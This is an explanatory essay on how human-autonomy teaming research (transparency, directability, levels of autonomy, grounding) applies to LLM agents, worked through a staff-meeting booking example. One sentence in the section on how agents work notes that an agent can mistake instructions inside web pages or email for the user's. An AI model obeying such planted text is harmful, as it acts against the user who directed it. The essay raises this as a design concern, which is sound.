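# Human-Autonomy Teaming Ideas in the Design of Language-Model Agents

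## What human-autonomy teaming research asked of machines

Human-autonomy teaming is the study of people and partly self-directed machines that work interdependently toward a common goal. It belongs to human factors, the discipline of fitting equipment and procedures to the people who use them, and many of its examples come from aviation, robotics and the military. Its researchers asked what a machine must do, besides performing its own task well, for a person to be able to work with it. Most of their answers predate the spread of LLM agents, systems in which a large language model repeatedly chooses actions, uses tools and reads the results to finish a task. People who hand work to such an agent have to direct it, check it and sometimes stop it, and pilots had much the same trouble with cockpit automation decades ago. This similarity is a reason to examine how much of the older work appears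 in the newer systems and how much of it fits them.

### Opaque, brittle and hard to redirect

The field grew out of complaints about automation. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) recounts how flight management systems, the most advanced cockpit systems, often left airline pilots wondering what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next. A crew would expect one maneuver and the aircraft would begin another, which researchers call an automation surprise. Most of these surprises are a nuisance, but some take an aircraft outside its permitted airspace or its operating limits.

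A NASA presentation by Lachter, Brandt and Shively (2017), *Developing a General Framework for Human Autonomy Teaming*, lists three problems with automation besides opacity. Automation was brittle, meaning that it handled a range of situations but needed a person at the edges of that range. People trusted it too much or too little. People who had been watching instead of flying also lost track of the situation, which made recovery harder when the automation failed. Better automation does not solve this last problem. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a survey of the field from the US science academies, credits Bainbridge (1983) with observing that more advanced automation makes the human contribution more crucial but leaves the human less likely to have the manual skills it requires.

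Teaming researchers tried to improve how people and automation worked together, rather than build automation that needed people less. In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) wrote that designers have to build in two properties from the beginning. Users must be able to see what the machine is doing and will do next, and they must be able to redirect it fluently when they see a need. Malin and colleagues had already described an operator and an intelligent system as a team whose members actively cooperate in a 1991 NASA report. The phrase "human-autonomy teaming" became common only in the second half of the 2010s, as software grew capable enough for experiments. By then, researchers were making stronger claims about the importance of teaming. Johnson and Vera (2019) called a lack of "teaming intelligence" one of the most prominent gaps in intelligent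 systems, and thought it could determine whether some of them were viable at all.

### What counted as a team member

*Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Lyons, Sycara and colleagues, 2021) marks where teaming begins by distinguishing automation from autonomy. It describes automation as doing a narrow job under conditions its designers fixed in advance, while autonomy can respond to situations nobody designed it for and has some authority over its own actions. The paper compares an autopilot with a drone flying as wingman. A pilot's life may depend on either one, but the pilot sets the autopilot's heading and altitude much as a passenger picks a floor in an elevator. The same pilot would probably recoil from a dangerous mission on which a drone had replaced the trusted human wingman, because that means giving up control and believing that the drone will help when it matters.

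A review of 76 empirical studies by Schelble, Barron and colleagues (2020), also titled *Human–Autonomy Teaming* and cited in later work under coauthor Thomas O'Neill's name, gives a stricter definition. A more recent scoping review, *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*, treats their concept as central to the field. In *Key Criteria and Challenges for Human-AI/Autonomy Teaming*, McNeese, who helped write the definition, restates its conditions: two or more members work interdependently toward a common goal, and at least one is an autonomous agent with its own role and a significant degree of agency. The full definition also requires people to recognize the agent as a member. It sets the minimum level of agency halfway up a ten-step scale of autonomy, where the system must propose an action itself and carry it out once a person approves. Software that only narrows down a list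 of options on request falls below that level and counts as a tool.

All 76 studies used simulations, 57 of them of military or emergency work, so they provide little evidence about ordinary offices. The recognition test is also awkward because it depends on the person as much as on the machine, so the same program could be a teammate to one user and a tool to another. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review of human-AI teaming studies, reports that people at work tend to view AI as a subordinate rather than a true teammate. The distinction has limited importance for a designer, since both kinds of user need to see what the program is doing and be able to redirect it.

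### Ten challenges, three properties, five principles

Klein and colleagues argued that when people carry out a task jointly, they agree to work together, stay predictable to one another, accept direction from one another and maintain common ground, the shared knowledge and assumptions they rely on to understand each other's signals. The agreement, which they called a Basic Compact, is usually unspoken. It obliges each party to give some weight to the joint goal, repair misunderstandings, and give notice before dropping out. For example, a driver rushing someone to the hospital turns on the emergency blinkers to warn other drivers not to count on the usual behavior. From this account, Klein and colleagues drew ten challenges for machines, given here with a short illustration of each.

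1. Enter a Basic Compact: an agent that is about to fail warns its teammates.
2. Model the other participants: the agent can tell a colleague who is stuck from one who is proceeding normally.
3. Be predictable: the agent does not adapt so eagerly to the operator's habits that the operator can no longer anticipate it.
4. Be directable: a person tightens a rule about what the agent may do, and the new limit takes effect without a change to the code.
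5. Reveal status and intentions: an autopilot displays its target altitude and its next maneuver.
6. Interpret signals: the agent registers that the operator has paused, or has begun to hurry.
7. Negotiate goals: when a storm closes the destination, the agent lays out the goals still within reach so that others can weigh in.
8. Plan collaboratively: people and agents keep revising the plan while they carry it out.
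9. Help manage attention: the agent points out the one change that matters and holds back the routine messages.
10. Control the cost of coordination: the agent keeps down the time that people spend on monitoring and signaling.

Klein and colleagues' example of ice on a wing involves several of these challenges. As ice makes the lift uneven, the automation compensates without the crew seeing it. The crew may learn of the trouble only when the automation nears the limit of what it can correct. They then take over late and unprepared, and the aircraft lurches as they do. Designers usually add an alarm that sounds at a set threshold, but Klein and colleagues observed that in practice a rigid threshold trips either too early, so that the machine interrupts constantly, or too late to be useful. The crew needs a sign that the automation is working unusually hard, and deciding when to give that sign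 requires a judgment about context that a fixed threshold can't make. Every extra signal also helps with the fifth challenge but makes the tenth somewhat harder to meet.

They did not expect machines to meet the requirements on the list soon. They wrote that no automation that existed in 2004 or was on the horizon could enter fully into the compacts that people make. They imagined that later agents might join a team as a young child or a novice does, taking language literally and understanding little nuance.

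Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) complained in *Coactive Design* that engineers found such lists hard to build from. They worked on robots and wanted requirements that a programmer could turn into interfaces and control code. They started from interdependence, which they defined as the relationships that two or more parties rely on to manage the dependencies in a joint task. Some dependencies are hard, as when a robot that can lift 50 pounds needs help with a heavier load. Others are soft, such as a colleague's remark that it has started to rain, which nobody strictly needs. Johnson and colleagues suspected that how teams handle soft dependencies is often what separates great teams from good ones.

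In their scheme, three properties let a team manage both kinds. Observability means making the relevant parts of one's own status, and of one's knowledge of the team, task and surroundings, visible to others. It also includes the ability to read others' signals. They cite a field study in which scientists sent commands to a robot in a desert and could have cleared up many of their problems if they had been able to watch it carry out the commands. Predictability means acting regularly enough that others can rely on one's actions when they plan their own. For example, a nurse can step into a corridor knowing which side the delivery robot will take. Directability is the ability to direct others' behavior and to be directed by them, whether through orders, suggestions or warnings.

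Johnson and colleagues fitted eight of the ten challenges into this scheme, treating goal negotiation, for instance, as a kind of mutual directability. They largely set aside the effort that coordination takes, but they warned against maximizing the three properties, since too much information can be as much of a problem as too little. Designers, they said, should aim for enough of each property to support the relationships they have chosen.

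At NASA's Ames Research Center, Jay Shively's group took up the same problem for people who fly or supervise aircraft. Shively was already presenting teaming as a remedy for brittle automation and misplaced trust in a talk of 2016, *Bi-Directional Communication*. The fuller statement of principles in Shively (2021), *Human Autonomy Teaming Architecture (Philosophy)*, has four that concern the working relationship:

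- Two-way communication: a pilot asks why the system chose airport A, and tells it that airport C has poor emergency medical care.
- Transparency: the pilot can find out what the system is doing, why, and what to expect next.
- Operator-directed interface: roles are not fixed, so a pilot who takes hold of the stick has thereby changed who is flying.
- Shared situation awareness: pilot and system work from the same picture of the aircraft and the weather around it.

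Shively's fifth principle is meaningful human control. Besides a way to stop the machine, the person needs enough time, information and options to change what happens.

Lachter and colleagues had tried an earlier version of these ideas in a simulated ground station, where each participant used automation to monitor 30 aircraft and reroute them in response to bad weather, system failures and medical emergencies. The original route planner displayed a ranked list of airports. The teaming version added the reasons for each recommendation, let operators change the weight of each factor, and used plain English categories in place of numbers that pilots had found misleading. Operators could also call a "play", a prepared plan with a stated goal and a division of the work between person and machine.

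Participants rated their preference for the teaming version at 8.5 out of 9. Their mean workload rating fell from 2.3 to 1.7, just short of statistical significance (p = .07). They also complained of too many announcements, the voice control worked badly, and some did not understand what a play was for. The ratings are good evidence that people liked the tools, but much weaker evidence that they chose better airports with them.

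The planner was easy to make transparent. Its predecessor, a cockpit aid for emergencies, estimated the risk of each route from separate probabilities of success for the legs of the flight, the approach and the runway, so designers had explicit factors to display. Lachter and colleagues cautioned that two-way communication of this kind may not suit automation that lacks structure. Their example was neural networks, a category that includes large language models.

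### How an LLM agent works

A language model takes in text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text, then runs the model again to get the next one. The model produces only text on its own, but it becomes an agent when a surrounding program, which developers often call a harness, connects that text to tools such as a web browser, a calendar or an email account.

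The harness first combines the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and a description of each tool into one text. The model then produces either a message for the user or a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool and supplies its inputs. If the model produces a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This loop may repeat a few times or many hundreds of times. It ends when the model produces a final answer, the harness reaches a limit on time or money, or a person stops it.

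A model's context is everything it receives at a given step. In the usual design the model does not change during a task, so a fact that should influence the fortieth step has to be in the context at that step. Contexts have a maximum length, so on a long task the harness cuts or summarizes older material, and a condition the user mentioned at the start can disappear. The context also fills with text the user didn't write, such as web pages and incoming email, and the model can mistake an instruction in that text for one from the user.

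In an invented example, an office manager asks an agent to arrange a two-day staff meeting in October for 30 people, some of whom will have to travel, on a budget of $20,000. The agent can read the staff calendars, search the web, send email and pay with a company card. It has to choose the dates, find a venue, book the travel and send the invitations. Early in one run, it searches for hotels with meeting rooms, finds one by a lake that can sleep everybody, and builds the rest of the plan around coaches to the lake. In another run, given an identically worded request, it first searches for conference centers. It chooses one downtown, so it needs a separate hotel but no coaches.

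Two runs can differ without either containing an error. The software usually picks each token at random in proportion to the model's probabilities, so two runs can diverge wherever more than one continuation is likely. Even when the software always picks the most likely token, small rounding differences in the hardware can change which of two nearly tied tokens it picks. The world also changes between runs, as when a hotel sells out or a search engine reorders its results. Each difference enters the context and affects later steps. As an illustration, if an agent had a 95 percent chance at each step of making the same choice as in an earlier run, independently of the other steps, the chance that it would repeat all of a 20-step run would be 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 percent.

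Agents built on this loop can have features that appear to meet the demands set out in teaming research. The table matches these features to the demands by appearance alone, using the staff meeting as the example. It does not show how well a feature meets a demand or where its designers got the idea.

| Demand | Put forward by | Agent feature that resembles it | In the staff meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
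| Two-way communication, goal negotiation | Shively; Klein and colleagues | Clarifying question | The agent asks whether the $20,000 has to cover travel |
| Predictability, collaborative planning | Johnson and colleagues; Klein and colleagues | Plan preview | The manager reads the planned steps, and may edit them, before any booking |
| Operator-directed interface, meaningful human control | Shively | Approval gate, with the user choosing which actions need one | The agent stops before it pays the venue's deposit |
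| Observability, transparency, shared situation awareness | Johnson and colleagues; Shively | Activity log | A running list shows the venues searched, the emails sent and the money spent |
| Directability | Christoffersen and Woods; Johnson and colleagues | Pause button, with a box for new instructions | The manager halts the travel bookings and changes the dates |

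## Setting how much the agent may do alone

An agent's designer has to decide how much it may do without asking before deciding where it should stop and ask. Human factors researchers have described this choice with numbered scales since the 1970s, and people who study LLM agents have recently written several more. Each step on a scale is a level of autonomy (older papers say level of automation), meaning how far a system acts without a person's involvement.

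Sheridan and Verplank published the best-known scale in 1978, for people controlling undersea vehicles from a distance. Later authors have reworded it, but its ten levels run roughly as follows:

1. The person does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer recommends one.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
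6. The computer allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then always reports what it did.
8. The computer acts, and reports only if the person asks.
9. The computer acts, and its own program determines whether to report.
10. The computer decides everything and acts without regard to the person.

An agent that shows the office manager three hotels for the staff meeting is at level 3, and one that pays the deposit once the manager approves is at level 5. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person learns afterwards, so the scale combines two separate things, who decides and who hears about the decision.

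*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) aims to provide an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It splits a task into four stages: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can be automated to a different level. In a hospital, software might diagnose a patient entirely by itself while the doctor still chooses the treatment. The manager could likewise let an agent search every hotel site in the region and rank what it finds, but still choose and book the hotel personally.

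### What experiments found as automation rose

The National Academies describe a "lumberjack effect", named after the saying that taller trees fall farther. More automation improves results when everything is working normally, but people come to depend on it and may do worse when it fails. Much of the evidence comes from a 2014 analysis that pooled 18 experiments. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation, and the analysts counted a later stage, or a higher level within a stage, as more automation.

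They ranked the conditions in each experiment by level of automation and by result, then measured how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of +1 means the result rose with every step up in automation, and −1 means it fell with every step.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
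| Situation awareness (grasp of what is happening and what comes next) | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

The results for awareness and workload were only borderline significant, and in two experiments workload rose strongly with automation. The evidence on performance is firmer. The analysts found no threshold below which automation brought its benefits without drawbacks, which counts against the common advice to choose a medium level.

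They separately analyzed six experiments in which the automation moved from analyzing information to choosing an action. In these, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The second figure appears to rest on only two experiments, since few of the six tested a breakdown. The analysts advised that people who may have to take over should keep some part in choosing actions and carrying them out. For the staff meeting, this would mean letting the agent compare hotels but keeping a person involved in picking one.

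These correlations measure how consistently performance changed with automation, but not how much it changed. Most of the experiments also used students. In a reply to the human factors researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that such data can predict performance in any reasonably complex system. They argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and that nobody can deduce their behavior from experiments on their parts. Kaber, too, was concerned that individual experiments on levels of automation gave inconsistent results.

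None of the 18 experiments involved an LLM agent, and they tested only complete breakdowns, after which people did the task by hand. An agent arranging a staff meeting is more likely to carry on with a wrong assumption, such as a budget that excludes travel, than to stop working, and the manager has to notice the mistake before taking over. More reliable agents may make this harder because their users are more likely to lose track of the situation, as pilots did when they watched instead of flying. The National Academies add that automation draws people's attention away by freeing them to do other work. A clearer display of the agent's activity helps only if someone looks at it.

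### Five roles for the user

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) proposed a scale of agent autonomy defined by what the user does. They listed the controls an agent must offer at each level and assigned some existing systems to each level based on public releases and demonstrations as of June 2025.

| Level | User's role | Required controls | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
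| L1 | Operator | The user does the planning, and invokes or approves each action | Microsoft Copilot (office assistant) |
| L2 | Collaborator | Control can pass either way, and both parties work from a shared record of progress | OpenAI Operator (uses a web browser) |
| L3 | Consultant | The user can give detailed feedback, beyond yes or no | Gemini Deep Research (writes research reports) |
| L4 | Approver | The agent requests approval for consequential actions, under conditions the user can change | Devin (writes software) |
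| L5 | Observer | The user has an emergency off switch | Voyager (plays Minecraft) |

With an L1 agent, the office manager plans the staff meeting. When the manager decides to settle the dates first and opens the calendars, the agent offers to find two days when most of the 30 people are free. It drafts an invitation on request but sends nothing without permission, and it leaves questions of preference, such as whether to meet at the lake or downtown, to the manager. Feng and colleagues consider this level well suited to high-stakes work that takes expertise. It also suits people learning a skill.

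At L2, the agent drafts a plan and the manager edits it, removing the coaches, keeping the choice of venue and leaving the train tickets to the agent. The two then work in parallel, and the manager can take over a half-finished hotel booking at any time. At L3, the agent does most of the planning and the work, asks what the staff would enjoy, and revises its plan when the manager objects. The manager can pause the agent and request changes, but may not be able to take over the booking or edit it directly.

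An L4 agent asks fewer and narrower questions than an L3 agent. An L3 agent would ask what the venue should offer, while an L4 agent picks the lake hotel itself and asks the manager only to approve the deposit. The manager can specify beforehand which actions need approval. Otherwise, the agent contacts the manager only when it cannot proceed, for instance because a site requires a password.

At L5 the manager can read an activity log and shut the agent off, but can't give it instructions. If the bank declines the card, the agent tries another way to pay or another hotel. Shutting it off stops all its work, which may leave the coaches booked but no hotel. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the risks of L5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases. They make exceptions for sealed environments, where the agent's actions cannot affect the outside world, and for work so complex that a person's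 corrections would introduce errors.

### A setting or an ability

Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level of autonomy is the developer's choice and does not simply follow from the agent's capability. In their example, an agent researches the economic effects of generative AI with the same model, tools and instructions at all five levels, and only the user's role changes. They define autonomy as how far an agent is designed to operate without the user, and agency as the capacity to form an intention and act on it. A developer can limit agency by limiting the agent's tools. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency but high autonomy if it runs all day unattended, while an agent with many tools that keeps asking for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

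Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, instead treat autonomy as an ability, an agent's capacity to operate without external guidance. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, had already separated two everyday senses of the term, self-sufficiency (the capability to take care of oneself) and self-directedness (freedom from outside control).

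Feng and colleagues' levels describe how self-directed an agent is. A developer can set this independently of the agent's self-sufficiency, but needs to know how self-sufficient the agent is to choose a sensible level. Bradshaw and colleagues call it over-trust when a machine has more freedom than competence. The opposite error is under-reliance, and their example is NASA's early Mars rovers, which a sizeable team of engineers micromanaged because failure would have cost so much. Ability also matters in Feng and colleagues' scheme because their proposed test grades an agent by how little help it needs to succeed.

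If the level of autonomy is a choice, a developer can commit to it, and Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates for that purpose. A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent with a given model, prompts and tools may operate in a given environment. The developer would give an outside body, such as a government institute or a nonprofit, a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a documented argument that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher. The outside body would run private tests and, if satisfied, issue a certificate that other developers and agents could read.

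They expect that certificates could help someone who combines agents from different developers avoid a group of L1 agents all waiting for instructions, or L5 agents that hardly communicate. Certificates might also improve the safety frameworks of AI companies, some of which treat an agent's ability to complete a dangerous task alone as the threshold for concern. An agent that can earn money only after a user clicks "approve" would not meet such a threshold, though in practice it is about as risky as one that needs no approval.

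The scheme would take a lot of work to maintain. A new tool or environment can change when an agent asks for help and so invalidate its certificate. Feng and colleagues suggest a faster procedure for minor updates, but a developer who changes models and tools every few weeks would still be renewing certificates constantly. Adjustable approvals also complicate certification. An L4 agent has to let users set the conditions for approval, and a user who removes nearly all of them has an agent close to L5. A certificate for the maximum level would therefore have to cover the loosest setting the agent permits.

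### Risk tiers, permissions and limits on single actions

Several schemes from 2026 use levels for more specific purposes. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) uses Feng and colleagues' levels to help decide how strictly an organization should govern an agent. L1 and L2 correspond to low risk, L3 and L4 to medium, and L5 to high. A reviewer also scores the agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including how reversible its actions are and which systems it can reach. A single 3 puts the agent in the high tier whatever its average, so low scores elsewhere cannot offset a serious danger. Low-tier agents need documentation and audit logs, medium-tier agents need measures such as a kill switch, and high-tier agents need outside validation and continuous monitoring.

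Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends a good deal on the reviewer. In their own example, they give an agent that makes purchases and payments a 1 for its authority to act, and it ends up in the medium tier. But their rubric assigns a 3 to full authority to execute transactions, and that score alone would have moved the agent to the high tier.

For software engineering, Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues (2026), in *An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering*, treat a level as a bundle of permissions. Their metamodel, a set of concepts for describing ways of working, has four kinds of authority:

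- to carry out a task
- to split it into smaller tasks
- to start new tasks
- to change the collaboration itself, including who takes part

A passive tool at AL0 and an assistant at AL1, which only makes suggestions, have none of these kinds of authority. AL2 adds the authority to carry out assigned tasks. AL3 adds the authority to split and start tasks, with a person approving critical decisions, and AL4 adds the authority to reorganize the collaboration. Hasan and colleagues match AL2 to levels 5–6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, AL3 to levels 6–7 and AL4 to levels 8–10.

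They do not attach the level permanently to the agent. They write it as a function,

AutonomyLevel = f(Task, Context, CollaborationPattern),

so the same agent might have AL3 on an experimental prototype and AL2 on software for a regulated industry. The permissions still accumulate in a fixed order, which leaves gaps. An agent that may split the staff meeting into jobs for people, but may not do any of the jobs, has no level on this scale. Hasan and colleagues call their work visionary, and they illustrate it on one tool for analyzing software requirements, without testing it on working teams.

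Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, adapts Parasuraman and colleagues' model to computer security and keeps only the stages of deciding and acting. The five levels are manual work (L0), advice (L1), approval of each action (L2), freedom within limits that a person sets in advance (L3) and full autonomy (L4). L2 and L4 have different meanings in Feng and colleagues' scale.

Ghanem assigns a maximum level to each action, regardless of which agent performs it. Five criteria determine that maximum: how much harm an error would do, whether anyone can undo it, how little time there is to review it, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker could influence the action. A testing program may look for crashes in an isolated environment at L4, run attacks against an isolated copy of a system at L3, and attack a live system only at L2. On this view, it is a mistake to ask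 whether the tester as a whole should be autonomous. Ghanem offers the central claims as hypotheses for others to test, so the scheme, like that of Hasan and colleagues, has not yet been shown to improve anyone's decisions.

### One agent, two levels

Suppose the office manager lets the agent search for venues freely but requires approval before it pays. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the search is at level 7 if the agent always lists what it looked at, and the payment is at level 5. The average, level 6, describes neither task, and it would be a dangerous description of the payment because at that level the agent pays unless the manager objects in time.

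Parasuraman and colleagues' stages separate searching for hotels from paying, because searching gathers information and paying is an action. The stages are less helpful if the agent may also email hotels without approval, because emailing and paying are both in the action stage.

Feng and colleagues would probably place the whole agent at L4, where it works alone until it reaches something consequential. That is accurate but leaves out a lot, since L4 covers both an agent that asks before every payment and one that asks only before payments above $5,000. Liu and colleagues' scheme would probably put the agent in the high tier with or without the approval gate, the manager's main safeguard, because the agent deals with hotels' systems and the rubric gives a 3 for reaching third-party systems.

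Ghanem's approach handles this case best, although it was designed for security work. A nonrefundable deposit is hard to undo and leaves time for review, so it needs approval at L2. A free room hold that lapses by itself resembles one of Ghanem's L3 examples, a block on suspicious network traffic that expires automatically. The drawback is that the manager now has a list of actions with limits instead of a single grade for the agent.

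The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) had already addressed this problem for uncrewed vehicles. It reviewed many studies of levels of autonomy funded by the US Department of Defense and recommended that the department stop using levels. The report found that they focused attention on the computer rather than on its collaboration with the operator. They also implied that a vehicle could stay at one level for an entire mission, though some functions may need a person while the computer handles others. The report recommended that designers instead allocate each function explicitly between person and computer, and let the allocation change with the phase of the mission and the rank of the people involved.

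Bradshaw and colleagues wrote in response to that work and added further objections. The group included people who had written *Coactive Design* and *Ten Challenges*, so this was the teaming researchers' case against levels. They pointed out that it is not always clear which of two actions is higher on a scale, and that a machine can be highly self-directed but not very self-sufficient. Levels also treat very different kinds of work as equivalent. They describe how duties are separated, while many of the difficulties lie in teamwork, and they give designers little help in turning an analysis into software. Feng and colleagues' scale is still a single ordered scale, but it avoids some of these problems because it starts from the person's role and lists controls that a developer can build.

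According to the National Academies, Kaber and Endsley defend levels of automation on four grounds. Levels give "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning, let researchers study how automation affects awareness, workload and performance, can change while work is under way, and concern decisions that every designer has to make anyway. The pooled experiments support the second point, since nobody could have combined them without some ordering of more and less automation. The third point addresses the complaint that levels stay fixed for a whole mission, but it does not by itself explain how to grade a system that is at several levels at once. Giving each function its own level solves that problem, and the National Academies define levels for a given task or function. The Defense Science Board also wanted a decision for each function, so the two sides are closer on this point than their language suggests.

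A single grade is still useful to people who will never read a list of permissions. Liu and colleagues cite the levels of driving automation set by SAE, an engineering standards body, as evidence that a scale can serve as a basis for regulation and industry practice. But driving is one activity, and most people know roughly what it includes, while the range of things an agent can do may grow whenever it gains a new tool. An agent's grade therefore needs a stated rule for combining its actions, such as basing the grade on the most consequential thing the agent may do without approval. Regulators and buyers could compare agents by that grade, but the office manager would still need the list, which might allow the agent to search, email hotels and hold rooms freely but require it to ask before paying.

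## Establishing what the user wants

The office manager's list of limits restricts what the agent may do, but it does not specify what kind of meeting the manager wants. A request for "a two-day staff meeting in October for 30 people, budget $20,000" leaves open whether the budget covers travel, and whether the staff are coming to plan next year's work or to get to know each other. Two people would settle these points by talking. Psychologists of language have described how people do this, and researchers now use that description to judge LLM agents.

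### How people come to understand each other

The common ground that Klein and colleagues wanted teammates to maintain has to be mutual, which means that people also know they share it. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) use the term "grounding" for the work of adding to common ground. Their first example is a real exchange in which Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she answers "no". Alan spoke the whole question in his first turn, but Clark and Brennan argue that he had not yet succeeded in asking it because Barbara had not understood it.

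Each contribution to a conversation therefore has two phases. In the presentation phase, one person says something for the other to consider. In the acceptance phase, the other gives evidence of having understood. Barbara's "have a car?" is evidence of trouble, so the acceptance phase expands to include a repair and ends only when she gives a fitting answer. The listener must understand what the speaker means as well as hear the words correctly. When Groucho Marx tells Chico that he wants him to meet Mr. Jones, Chico asks where he should meet him, because he thinks Groucho is arranging a meeting rather than making an introduction.

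People look for positive evidence that they have been understood, rather than assuming so until someone objects. This evidence may be an acknowledgment such as "uh huh", a next turn that fits what they said, or steady attention. How much they want depends on what is at stake. Clark and Brennan's grounding criterion is that both parties believe the listener has understood well enough for current purposes. Callers to British directory inquiries repeated the telephone number back more than 70 percent of the time, since one wrong digit makes a number useless. To check that they mean the same person, people more often offer their own description than repeat the one they heard. For example, one speaker mentions "that young gentleman from the park", and the other asks whether this is Joe Wright.

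People also try to limit the total work that speaker and listener do. Saying something imperfect and letting the listener help complete it is often quicker than composing a perfect sentence. A short request to an agent is reasonable by this standard if the agent does its share of the repair.

The medium affects how much effort it takes to repair a misunderstanding. A listener across a table can just look puzzled, but a reader of a letter has to write back, so letter writers take more care to avoid mistakes before sending them. Clark and Brennan also observe that mistakes tend to snowball, which is why speakers correct them quickly. Requests to an agent are written casually, but misunderstandings can take a lot of work to repair. The manager types a request as quickly as a chat message and leaves, and the agent may then work for an hour on a misreading.

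### From the words to the intent

Teaming researchers extended this problem from the meaning of an instruction to its purpose. In *Issues in Human‒Agent Communication*, a US Army report, Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues (2019) give the example of telling a robot to "put a glass of water down". A person would know not to drop the glass or leave it on the floor. They would look for a table, and ask only if there was no obvious place to put it. A robot could recognize every word and still do the wrong thing, because the order doesn't state its purpose.

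Barnes and colleagues draw on the military idea of commander's intent, which is the commander's overall aim rather than a specific plan for achieving it. It usually combines competing goals, such as taking an objective as fast as possible and with the least loss of life, so the staff prepare options with different trade-offs. It also implies that people may abandon the chosen plan if a better one appears during the fighting, which they can do sensibly only if they know what the plan was meant to achieve.

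Shared intent, in this sense, means that the person and agent have compatible understandings of the goal, its reasons and its limits. For the staff meeting, the goal is two days together in October. The reason might be that two offices have merged and their staff hardly know each other. The limits might be that the $20,000 includes travel and that nobody should be away on a Friday night. If the lake hotel sells out, an agent given only the goal may book the nearest conference center, while one also given the reason can look for another place where everyone stays under one roof.

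IMPACT, a project that Barnes and colleagues describe, let operators of uncrewed vehicles enter their intent. The operator chose a general mission type and set priorities for factors such as timeliness and sensors. The software then produced several plans and showed how well each met those priorities, so the operator could check how the software had interpreted them. The operator could also change priorities during a mission. If a ground robot on its way to watch a bridge fell behind schedule, the operator could give timeliness more weight and get a new plan, or propose sending an aircraft and have the software work out the consequences.

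This arrangement depended on a short list of criteria that both the operator and the software could read. The manager's request has no such list, and nobody has defined a scale for whether the staff will get to know each other. The manager can tell an LLM agent far more in ordinary language than an IMPACT operator could express, but loses the display that showed how the software had interpreted the request.

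### What user and agent have to tell each other

Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues (2024) give the fullest account of grounding for LLM agents in *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*. They work at Microsoft and the Allen Institute for AI and cite Clark and Brennan directly, so this is one teaming idea whose influence on agent design is documented. They use "common ground" to mean practical alignment about goals and actions, without implying that agents understand as people do. They identify twelve challenges, shown here with examples from the staff meeting.

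| Direction | Challenge | In the staff meeting |
|---|---|---|
| User to agent | What should the agent achieve? | A planning session, or a chance to get acquainted |
| User to agent | What preferences should it respect? | Trains before flights, and no shared rooms |
| User to agent | What should it do differently next time? | Avoid the school holidays |
| Agent to user | What can it do? | It can email hotels but not telephone them |
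| Agent to user | What is it about to do? | Pay a nonrefundable deposit |
| Agent to user | What is it doing now? | Waiting for three quotes |
| Agent to user | Were there side effects? | It opened an account on a booking site |
| Agent to user | Did it achieve the goal? | Everyone has a room, and the total is under $20,000 |
| Both | How can the user verify its behavior? | The manager can check what the agent took the budget to cover |
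| Both | How can it behave consistently? | Two identical requests do not produce unrelated plans without explanation |
| Both | How much detail is appropriate? | One message about the venue instead of forty |
| Both | Which past interactions should it consider? | Last year's complaints about the food, but not the manager's private trips |

Bansal and colleagues illustrate the first challenge with an agent that mistakes a business trip for a vacation. It books scenic flights with several layovers and a luxury resort far from the meeting. Older assistants were less likely to make this kind of mistake because they matched requests like "set an alarm for 8" to one of a small number of built-in skills. Older planning software required users to state the goal in a formal language, which was precise but awkward. A plain-language request for a task with dozens of steps is neither limited to a few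 built-in skills nor stated formally, so an agent can more easily misunderstand it.

An agent can resolve an ambiguity by asking the user or by using what it already knows. In another example, a user asks for the top papers by Peter Clark, and several researchers have that name. The agent could ask which one, or choose the Peter Clark who works in the user's field or whom the user has cited before. Choosing saves the user a question, but the user may not notice that the agent made a choice. Asking every time can make users repeat themselves, as when an email assistant keeps requesting the preferred tone and length from someone who has already given them.

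Bansal and colleagues based their list on earlier literature and their own experience of building agents. They do not rank the twelve problems or measure how often each occurs. Other researchers have measured how often models ask users questions.

### How often models ask

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) compares messages written by language models with those people wrote at the same points in recorded conversations. The conversations were emotional support sessions, English lessons, and attempts to persuade someone to give to charity. For each message from the supporter, teacher or persuader, the researchers gave a model the preceding conversation and had it write its own version. A second model then labeled both sets of messages for three grounding acts (clarifying questions, follow-up questions and plain acknowledgments). The generated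 messages were on average 77.5 percent less likely than the human ones to contain a grounding act. In the emotional support sessions, GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions in 11 percent of its messages, compared with 28 percent for people, and never asked for clarification.

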